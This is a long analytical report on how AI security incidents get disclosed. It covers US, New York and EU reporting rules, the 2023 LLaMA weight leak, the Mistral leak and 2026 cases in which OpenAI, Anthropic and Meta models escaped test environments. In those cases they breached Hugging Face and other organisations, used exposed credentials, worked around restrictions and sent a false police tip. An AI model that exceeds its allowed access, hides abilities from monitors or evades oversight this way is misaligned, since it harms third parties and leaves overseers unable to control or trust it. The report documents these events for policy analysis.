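KQED asked how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to mention it, and nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, and Reuters later linked OpenAI to the German website. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, California's law covered none of these incidents.

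In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for a stronger version. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Such monitoring would catch another incident like the one at Hugging Face but not a thief who broke into OpenAI, although the company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

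New York briefly had a stricter definition. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, counted unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a reportable safety incident, according to Mondaq. The access qualified if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was hurt, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. The theft of a highly capable model would have had a good chance of meeting that test.

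The governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the old article and replaced its definition with California's, including the words "that results in death or bodily injury". It passed the state Senate 58 to 1 and became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. From 1 January 2027, when the amended act takes effect, developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. Those reports are also exempt from public records law, and the first anonymised yearly report is due in 2028.

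Both states set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, so the theft of a model trained with fewer could fall outside both laws even if someone died.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists the removal of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and calls for a first report within five days even if no one is injured. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

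This is the AI rule that comes closest to covering a theft with no visible victims, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the public. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

**US securities rules.** Only one rule leads directly to a public announcement, and it was not written for AI. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies with registered securities to disclose a cybersecurity incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but not to a privately held lab unless it goes public.

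The company decides whether the incident is material, and it may not delay that decision unreasonably. If its products still worked after a theft, it might conclude that it had suffered little damage, but investors might disagree if they later learned that a rival had the same model. The US attorney general can postpone the filing if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, by up to 120 days in extraordinary cases. The theft of a frontier model by a foreign state is an obvious candidate for postponement.

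| Rule | Does a theft that hurts nobody count? | Who gets the report, and when | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | State emergency office, 15 days | Only anonymised yearly figures, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | State office, 72 hours | Only anonymised yearly figures, from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | EU AI Office, 5 days | No duty to tell the public |
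| US securities rules | Yes, if material to investors | Investors, 4 business days | Yes, through a public filing |

### Reasons to stay silent

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not contact the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government and saw no threat to national security.

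The first of those reasons would also apply to stolen weights, which contain no customer records. The second depends on who was responsible, which the company judged without help from the agency best placed to check.

A lab whose weights were stolen would have further reasons to keep quiet. An announcement could alarm customers and investors, invite lawsuits, attract other attackers to the same weakness and alert the thief to the investigation. Some of these are good reasons to stay quiet, at least for a few weeks.

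Governments have similar reasons to stay quiet. Officials who accuse a foreign state may have to reveal how they know, and an intelligence service that can watch the thief may prefer to keep watching. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), published two days after OpenAI admitted the July escape, reported that the FBI had declined to comment. OpenAI had already been in contact with law enforcement, so the authorities knew, but the public heard about the escape from the companies involved.

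Sometimes a government wants to make a theft public. The American agencies publicised the distillation campaigns while Washington was arguing about chip exports and sanctions on Chinese companies, and the labs had an interest in protection from cheaper competitors. Publicising a theft by China might also be useful to both the government and the labs. A theft is more likely to stay secret if the thief was an ordinary criminal who got in through a weak password, because the lab would look careless and nobody in Washington could use the theft to support a policy.

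### How the news would get out

The forum intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year after OpenAI told its staff, which suggests that employees can keep a secret longer than one might expect. The eventual report relied on people who knew about the intrusion. Shortly before the report, Leopold Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach on a podcast. He had previously warned the board that the company was not doing enough to keep foreign spies out. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, saying that he had leaked other information. He called the dismissal political, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it.

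California's SB 53 protects employees who speak up, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The whistleblower section uses a broader definition of weight theft, which includes damage to or loss of property as well as injury, so an engineer who guards the weights should qualify. The section protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority or somebody inside the company with the power to investigate, but not to a reporter. An employee's report to the attorney general is also exempt from public records law.

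An employee would need legal grounds too. Failing to report a theft that hurt nobody doesn't break SB 53, so the employee would have to show a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a different violation. The most likely violation is that the lab broke its own published commitments. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A lab could therefore say nothing about a theft without breaking the law, but it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for assuring the public that its protections had worked when it knew they had not. The penalty is small for a company of that size, but a lawsuit by the attorney general would be public and would give reporters an official accusation to quote.

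In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to make such reports through the office's secure whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

Reporters, prosecutors and security researchers have less reason to wait. Reuters connected OpenAI to the German website about four months after the event. A criminal charge generally becomes public when prosecutors bring it to court, which is how most people heard of Ding. Cathedral publicised its own break-in. Rival labs would enjoy a competitor's embarrassment, but they are a less certain source because they share its weaknesses and an accusation would invite questions about their own security.

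The thief might also reveal the theft, as criminals do when they publish the data of victims who refuse to pay a ransom. A state that wanted to use the model would have no reason to do so, so theft by a capable state is the kind most likely to stay secret, though it is also the kind that most worries security officials. If such a theft did become public, the source would probably be an employee or official speaking to a reporter months or years later.

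Outside investigators could shorten that delay, but they now depend on the lab's cooperation. Mission Local noted that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research could study the July escape because OpenAI let them in. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that outside researchers had received limited information and only a few days for their review. He also said that much of what regulators and the public know comes from voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up, sometimes damaging their careers. The bill he was supporting, which two New York lawmakers introduced at the end of October 2026, would require large developers to admit independent examiners licensed by the state. Those examiners might learn of a theft that a lab had kept secret.

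## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model publicly online, though Meta had meant to share them only with approved researchers. The leak is the clearest case so far of a major AI company's restricted weights becoming public. People could learn of it without a whistleblower because anyone could download the files and try the model.

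### Release and leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, or weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described it as a model that researchers could study without vast computing resources. Meta published the code but gave out the weights case by case to applicants from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. It added a noncommercial licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

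Meta's vetting seems to have been loose. In *LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter reported getting the weights very quickly after writing "None" in the compulsory field for previous publications. Another thought the way Meta distributed the model made a leak inevitable. Someone countered that OPT-175B, also available only on request, had not leaked.

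On Friday 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the model. A torrent spreads a file among its downloaders' computers, so a company has no central copy to remove. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, its spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a copyright complaint dated 20 March, a contractor asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project by the developer Shawn Presser. GitHub removed 403 repositories, counting the original and its copies.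 Presser had given The Verge an interview about the leak two weeks before the notice, and later posted the transcript online as shawwn (2023). The takedowns made the weights harder to find but did not affect the copies people already had.

### What developers built

Programmers adapted the model within days. The best-known chronology comes from a leaked internal memo by a Google researcher. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* but said they disagreed with its argument.

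| Date in 2023 | Development |
|---|---|
| 12 March | A developer runs LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, though too slowly to be useful |
| 13 March | Stanford University releases Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions; another developer's software makes such training possible within hours on one graphics card |
| 18 March | A developer gets LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook |
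| 19 March | A group from several universities releases Vicuna, a chatbot that cost $300 to train |
| 3 April | Researchers at Berkeley release Koala; in more than half of comparisons, users prefer it to ChatGPT or have no preference |

University teams could have obtained the weights from Meta legitimately, so some of this might have happened without the leak, but hobbyists would have found it much harder to take part.

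The new versions were noticeably better than the original. Vicuna's developers had GPT-4 grade the answers of several chatbots, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the results. On a scale where ChatGPT scored 100, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68, Alpaca 76 and Vicuna 92, one point below Google's Bard. Even the enthusiastic Google memo called this method "suspect", but nobody disputed that the models had improved.

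The memo's author considered Meta "the one clear winner", because thousands of unpaid people were now improving its technology and it was free to use their work. Companies do not usually benefit when their weights leak, but Meta could because it made its money from advertising and did not need to sell access to LLaMA.

### Alarm, scepticism and limited coverage

While developers celebrated, security and policy specialists expected trouble. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish's prediction that personalised spam and phishing would follow. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", because it was still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about LLaMA's unknown abilities than its known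 ones. He wrote that each widely distributed model created another chance that somebody would discover a dangerous feature.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted the prediction about spam. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they noted that slightly weaker models had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. Journalists had found plenty of other misuse, such as students cheating on homework and a news site publishing bad investment advice, so malicious use would probably have come to light too. They also argued that the hard part for scammers had always been finding the few people who will fall for a scam, not writing the spam. They suggested that people should lower their estimate of the risk if reports of malicious use were still missing after a few months.

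Nobody appears to have published a count of news stories about the leak or a measure of search interest in it, so any judgement about the size of the coverage is an impression. The early reports came mostly from technology and security outlets. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023), published in *Fortune*'s technology newsletter on 8 March, began with a TikTok clip in which Taylor Swift seemed to complain about her poorer fans. The clip was an easier introduction to the subject than the model weights. The headline presented the leak as a debate about how companies should share research, a milder subject than a security failure.

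GPT-4 was also bound to draw reporters away from the leak. OpenAI released it on 14 March, 11 days after the torrent appeared. It was more capable than LLaMA, and anyone could pay to use it.

### The senators' letter

Washington's most direct response came on 6 June, three months after the leak, when the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and blamed the company, writing that Meta "should have known" the model would spread given the minimal protections. They also suspected a commercial motive, since Meta's chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its success.

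The senators gave one test of the model's behaviour, in which ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be somebody's son in need of money and LLaMA complied. Their examples of actual misuse were weaker. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca soon after release because it gave false and troubling answers. Most of the other harms in the letter were ones the senators expected or ones that other AI systems had caused.

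They gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions, including:

- how many researchers it had approved, and how it had vetted them;
- what it had done to prevent a leak, and to track fraud and spam on its own platforms afterwards;
- whether it had changed its policy on sharing models;
- whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an online service without handing over the weights;
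- whether it had trained LLaMA on posts or other data from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

Meta does not seem to have published a reply to the Senate letter. Zuckerberg declined to comment but told staff that the company remained committed to open research, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The experts in that article mostly defended Meta. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" meant to intimidate open-source developers. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was building its own open model, said spammers had much cheaper tools. William Falcon, who ran another AI firm, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Several of them had a commercial interest in open models, which explains how quickly Meta found allies, though it doesn't make them wrong.

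Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a version that businesses could use. Meta released Llama 2 in July, this time letting anyone who accepted its licence download the weights.

Blumenthal returned to the subject at a U.S. Senate hearing on AI on 25 July. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he said that the first LLaMA "was leaked or it was somehow made known", and that the second version came with better safety documentation but seemed to serve Meta's business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited". Amodei was much more worried about later models, because a company cannot control a model once its weights are released.

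At the same hearing Blumenthal complained that AI companies had no duty to report their failures, a gap that lawmakers have since only partly filled. In September he and Hawley proposed a framework for AI law that would have required developers of sophisticated models to register with an independent oversight body, according to Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) records that Blumenthal was still calling it a draft a year later. The framework covered AI in general, and the senators might well have proposed it without the LLaMA leak.

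### Why no scandal formed

The leak had several of the ingredients that Kepplinger lists. Meta was rich and already unpopular, it could have decided differently, and a selfish motive was plausible. Two senators from opposite parties accused it of wrongdoing. The missing ingredient was agreement that Meta had done something wrong.

One reason is that LLaMA was unimpressive for its time. It was the most capable language model that anyone could download, but the public could already use ChatGPT, which was better. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than existing open ones. By June, an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had published a model that Manning considered better than LLaMA. He concluded that withholding LLaMA would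 not have made much difference.

Nobody could identify a victim. Critics had predicted spam and fraud, but both were common before the leak, and someone who receives a scam email cannot tell which model wrote it.

There was also little hidden information to produce a cover-up effect. Meta never denied the leak, and anyone who doubted its importance could run the model. The company might have faced awkward questions about its vetting if it had kept insisting that the weights had to stay restricted, but it began giving weights away with Llama 2, which made the earlier loss hard to criticize.

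These explanations overlap, and a single case can't separate them. Meta's change of policy seems the weakest, because the story had already faded from general news by July. The lack of a victim and the model's mediocre quality probably explain more.

### Misuse since 2023

In the short term, the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed mostly supported their view. By June the senators, who had good reason to look for malicious use, had found very little. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, did record an early case, *Alleged Exploitation of Meta's Open-Source LLaMA Model for NSFW and Violent Content*, in which people allegedly created graphic and explicit chatbots.

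More serious reports came later. In February 2025 OpenAI described "Peer Review", its name for a Chinese state-linked project to monitor critical speech on Western social media. The AI Incident Database lists the tool as apparently based on Llama. OpenAI noticed it only because one of the developers allegedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the code. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported on criminal use of open models, including Llama and Google's Gemma, for scams, phishing, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) puts the number of exploited models in the thousands.

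So the people who warned about misuse were right, but early. However, Meta had been publishing its models deliberately since July 2023, and none of these later reports traces the harm to the torrent on 4chan. The reports are relevant to the wider debate over open-weight models, which grew much more intense in 2026, but they add nothing to the case against Meta for the original leak.

### The Mistral leak of January 2024

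A smaller leak the following year caused even less trouble. At the end of January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, and users of 4chan and other forums soon suspected that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Some thought its answers were good enough to compare it to GPT-4. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model.

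Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, and told his followers to expect better models soon. He did not publicly demand the model's removal. A leak from a customer could have raised hard questions about how Mistral protected its weights, but the company had made its name by publishing models, and most people following the story were pleased to have another. Coverage seems to have stayed almost entirely within the technology press.

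### What the LLaMA case can predict

The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how people react when a modest model leaks and everyone can obtain it. It fits the prediction that the story would fade. It also partly fits the prediction that the story would turn into a quarrel about something else, since within two days the senators' complaint about security became an argument over open-source software. People would probably react the same way if another lab lost a model no better than those already available for free.

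If someone secretly stole a far stronger model, outsiders could not download it to check whether the alarm was justified, as they could with LLaMA. They would have to rely on what the lab and government officials told them. Developers would gain nothing from the theft and would have no reason to defend the lab. A company that depends on selling access to its best model could not follow Meta in publishing its next model.

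The senators' reaction may apply better to a future theft. Meta's spokesperson blamed people who had got round the approval process, but Blumenthal and Hawley blamed Meta for making that so easy. A lab with weak security could expect the same blame even if a foreign spy had taken its weights, and senators would probably question it in much less than three months.

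## The 2026 escapes from OpenAI and Anthropic tests

During tests, AI models at OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs left their closed environments and entered outside organisations' systems. In July 2026, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill two days after OpenAI admitted to its incident. By contrast, two senators took three months to write to Meta about the LLaMA leak. The escapes come closer than any other lab failure to showing how people react to a serious lapse that injures nobody.

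### The first week

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose the breach. On 16 July, it wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the models its users download. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called this one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. At that point, the story mainly interested people who follow the industry.

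On Tuesday 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest public model, and a more capable model that it had not released. It called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". The German broadcaster DW covered the story the next day in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), which drew on reports from three international news agencies. By 2 August the story had reached *Face the Nation*, the American Sunday politics programme. *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (CBS News, 2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, describing the incident as "very weird and unprecedented". Hardly any of the LLaMA coverage had reached that far beyond the technology press.

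Between 20 and 22 July, the attack itself did not change, but people learned that the company responsible was the maker of ChatGPT. A theft by someone unknown might get the kind of coverage that the Hugging Face attack got in its first five days.

OpenAI titled its admission "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" and ended it with a quotation from Delangue, who was "grateful for the collaboration". A scandal is less likely when the victim, here Hugging Face, thanks the company responsible. That goodwill may not have lasted, since by October *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks failures of AI agents, referred to "the Hugging Face lawsuit".

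### What kept the story alive

The dates of new disclosures show how often reporters got something new to write about and where it came from, but not how many people were following the story.

| Date in 2026 | What came out | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an AI agent | A victim |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | A culprit |
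| 28 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI publish more details | Documents, and accounts on four other services |
| End of July | Anthropic reports that Claude entered three organisations | A second lab |
| Early August | Meta reports a breach during safety testing | A third lab |
| 24 August | News of a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general | An official inquiry |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Warning signs that staff had missed |
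| 17 September | Report that the agents had probed Hugging Face in May | An earlier start |
| 25 September | OpenAI updates its account, having notified dozens of third parties | Many more organisations, and users' images |
| 29 September | Report of ignored staff warnings; apology to Australia | Insiders, and a government as victim |
| 1 October | OpenAI has alerted more than 100 organisations | A larger number |
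| 9 October | Anthropic reports unintended actions on real websites | A false tip to the police |
| 14 October | The European Commission has questioned both companies | A second official inquiry |
| 4 December | Report that the Commission plans formal investigations | A possible fine |

The longest gap, from mid-October to early December, is also the most recent, so the flow of news may have been slowing.

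The growing number of victims drove much of the public reaction. On 28 July OpenAI described a "small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials, including four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face attack. Two months later, *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that OpenAI had written to dozens of third parties. Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, put the number above 100 by early October. These figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had widened its search to include cases where a model had merely posted unwanted material on somebody's website, which it called "agent spam". It still considered the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case it had found. People who read only the headlines saw the number rise without this context.

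Some victims could also cause OpenAI more trouble than others. On 29 September the company apologised to Australia, named four government agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, and set up a local taskforce, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. A few days earlier it had admitted that its tools had posted ChatGPT users' images on the internet. Aristegui Noticias' *OpenAI acepta que sus herramientas publicaron por error imágenes de usuarios* (2026) reported the company's explanation that the images came from accounts whose owners had let it use their data to improve its models. Until then the victims had been companies and agencies, but these were private people who probably did not expect their images to be published when they agreed to share their data.

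The published documents also did damage by making the escapes look avoidable. Hugging Face published a 23-page account, which a Fortune (2026) reporter compared to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. According to Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. A month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission. OpenAI also found that its training might have rewarded models for similar behaviour. The agents had also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, an awkward admission for a company that has to protect its model weights from theft.

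Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) then reported that the affair had started earlier, in May, when OpenAI's agents took over some Hugging Face users' accounts and searched the site for weaknesses.

### The ignored warnings

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees told the Times that the company added no security measures.

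This is the accusation of selfishness that Kepplinger's list requires. Critics could previously only suspect that OpenAI had put its release dates first, but in the emails executives gave the schedule as their reason. Reporters had also begun to look at the company's security more broadly. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times investigation, includes claims by independent researchers who had found ways to see employees' messages, internal source code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They said OpenAI had not taken their reports seriously at first. A spokesperson answered that the company takes every report seriously, acts promptly on the flaws researchers submit, and had slowed some of its AI development. An escape from a testing environment had thus led to questions about OpenAI's security as a whole, and a company that later lost its weights would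 already face those questions.

The following Saturday another OpenAI employee resigned in an article for *The Atlantic*. Ruberry quotes his view that "the current path is unacceptable".

None of this quite amounts to the cover-up effect. The Times did not show that OpenAI had lied about the July attack, and much of the damaging information came from OpenAI's own publications. But OpenAI released it in instalments, and each one made news. To outsiders, a company that publishes what it knows as it learns it looks rather like one that admits only what it has to. OpenAI could have avoided this by saying nothing until its review was complete, but it would then have faced a better-founded charge of hiding the facts.

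### More than one lab

Anthropic said at the end of July that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Nolan (2026) reported the following week in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Meta had become the third major lab to disclose such a breach. By late September the Times was also counting Google among these labs.

This was probably a relief for OpenAI, because a lapse that four companies share looks less like one company's negligence, but it hurt the industry for the same reason. The Times reported that OpenAI still faced the closest scrutiny because it had the largest number of alarming incidents and, according to experts, some of the most troubling.

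Anthropic returned to the subject on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times separately covered a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably took up very little of anyone's time, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

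The tip did far less harm than the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it is much easier to picture, because people understand lying to the police about a murder better than they understand production servers. If Birkland is right that tangible events spread more widely, small and absurd incidents like this one may shape opinion more than serious ones.

### Doubts about OpenAI's account

OpenAI's first statement satisfied few specialists. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported their complaints. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted the company to share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left for a rival, asked for a detailed transcript and particularly wanted to know whether the main agent knew what the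 agents working under it were doing. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted 13 points that needed explaining. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions at a press event, saying the investigation was still under way.

These critics accepted that the attack had happened but objected that outsiders could not judge its causes. Their pressure had some effect. On 29 July OpenAI announced that Redwood Research, Greenblatt's own organisation, would assess the models' behaviour jointly with METR and publish the findings. The technical report in August also answered some of the questions, identifying the unreleased model as the main driver of the attack.

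There was also a dispute about when OpenAI noticed the attack. The company wrote that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Perrigo (2026) wrote in the *TIME* article *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI employees were unaware of the attack for several days. Both accounts can be true if the security team noticed the activity late.

Others rejected the idea that the models had gone rogue. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote that such agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". The distinction matters because "rogue AI" suggests that nobody in particular is at fault. Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, called for the company to replace its management and compared the affair to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s American car notorious for its vulnerable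 fuel tank. OpenAI at first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, but by September it was saying that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee behind AI 2027, told the Times that OpenAI had poor security controls and had trained its models carelessly, and that its competitors were not much better.

### The argument over open-weight models

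Within a week of OpenAI's admission, much of the industry had shifted to arguing about whether companies should publish model weights. The attack had come from closed models, whose weights were not public, while an open-weight model from China had helped Hugging Face investigate. Everyone who already had a position on publishing weights could use the incident to support it.

On 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward, Axios reported that the Trump administration was already considering a ban on the leading Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. According to Perrigo, the industry feared that officials would now respond to the attack by restricting open models in general. On Friday 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter urging the government not to ban open models. OpenAI and Google, which both sell access to closed models,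 signed later. On Monday 27 July, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for defending computer systems.

They argued that defenders need models they can run themselves. Nvidia wrote that when defenders can't "inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own infrastructure", they are limited just when speed matters most. The programmer Simon Willison, who, unlike Nvidia, doesn't sell chips, thought the episode was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. Delangue made the broader point, in OpenAI's own announcement, that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

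Safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. Perrigo cites an estimate that open models are roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones, so anyone might soon be able to download a model as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. An open model is as hard to control as a stolen one, so a theft of weights would almost certainly set off the same argument.

The two sides were partly talking about different periods. The coalition had the stronger case about July 2026, when the attackers were closed models and an open one helped to stop them. The advocates were worried about the following year, and one defender's success is weak evidence of what happens when every attacker has such a model too. It is also unclear how far the incident supports publishing weights. Hugging Face needed a model that would cooperate, and a closed one with looser rules for trusted defenders might have been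 enough. OpenAI quickly added the company to a programme of that kind. Supporters of open weights would reply that defenders shouldn't need a supplier's permission in an emergency, least of all when the supplier's own model is attacking them.

Anthropic neither signed the letter nor joined the alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of capability before release, whether open or closed, to determine how dangerous open models are. This is a reasonable compromise, but Anthropic sells only closed models and would lose less than its open rivals if the tests went badly. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in its position, since anyone who runs an open model needs chips.

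As predicted, the security failure turned into a quarrel about something else, in less than a week. But the original story also continued, which the prediction had not included. A letter about what the government should leave alone must have been a more comfortable subject for OpenAI than its own testing, but the subpoenas and the Times investigation still followed.

### What safety campaigners gained

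OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", a term already used by people who had spent years predicting one. Muncaster (2026) reported this in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* on 27 August, the day after the technical report. By October, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had described the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down, in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Support for a slowdown now extended beyond campaigners, and Amodei had become one of its most prominent advocates.

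The campaigners' clearest gain came in August, when OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices. Hubinger and Shah had hoped a warning shot would have this effect. But the pause was brief. OpenAI had released Astra by November, when it announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Bills in Congress

On 23 July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. As Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do it. The Next Web listed the events that would allow the government to step in, among them:

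- a model pursues a goal its developers didn't intend;
- it hides an ability from the systems that monitor it;
- it resists being shut down;
- it kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage.

A developer without a kill switch could face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order could face up to $20 million a day.

Unlike California's reporting law, the bill doesn't require casualties, so the July escape might have qualified under its first item. The bill exempts tests of dangerous behaviour in controlled conditions. A company whose model escaped from such a test could claim the exemption, though it would be hard to argue that the conditions were still controlled.

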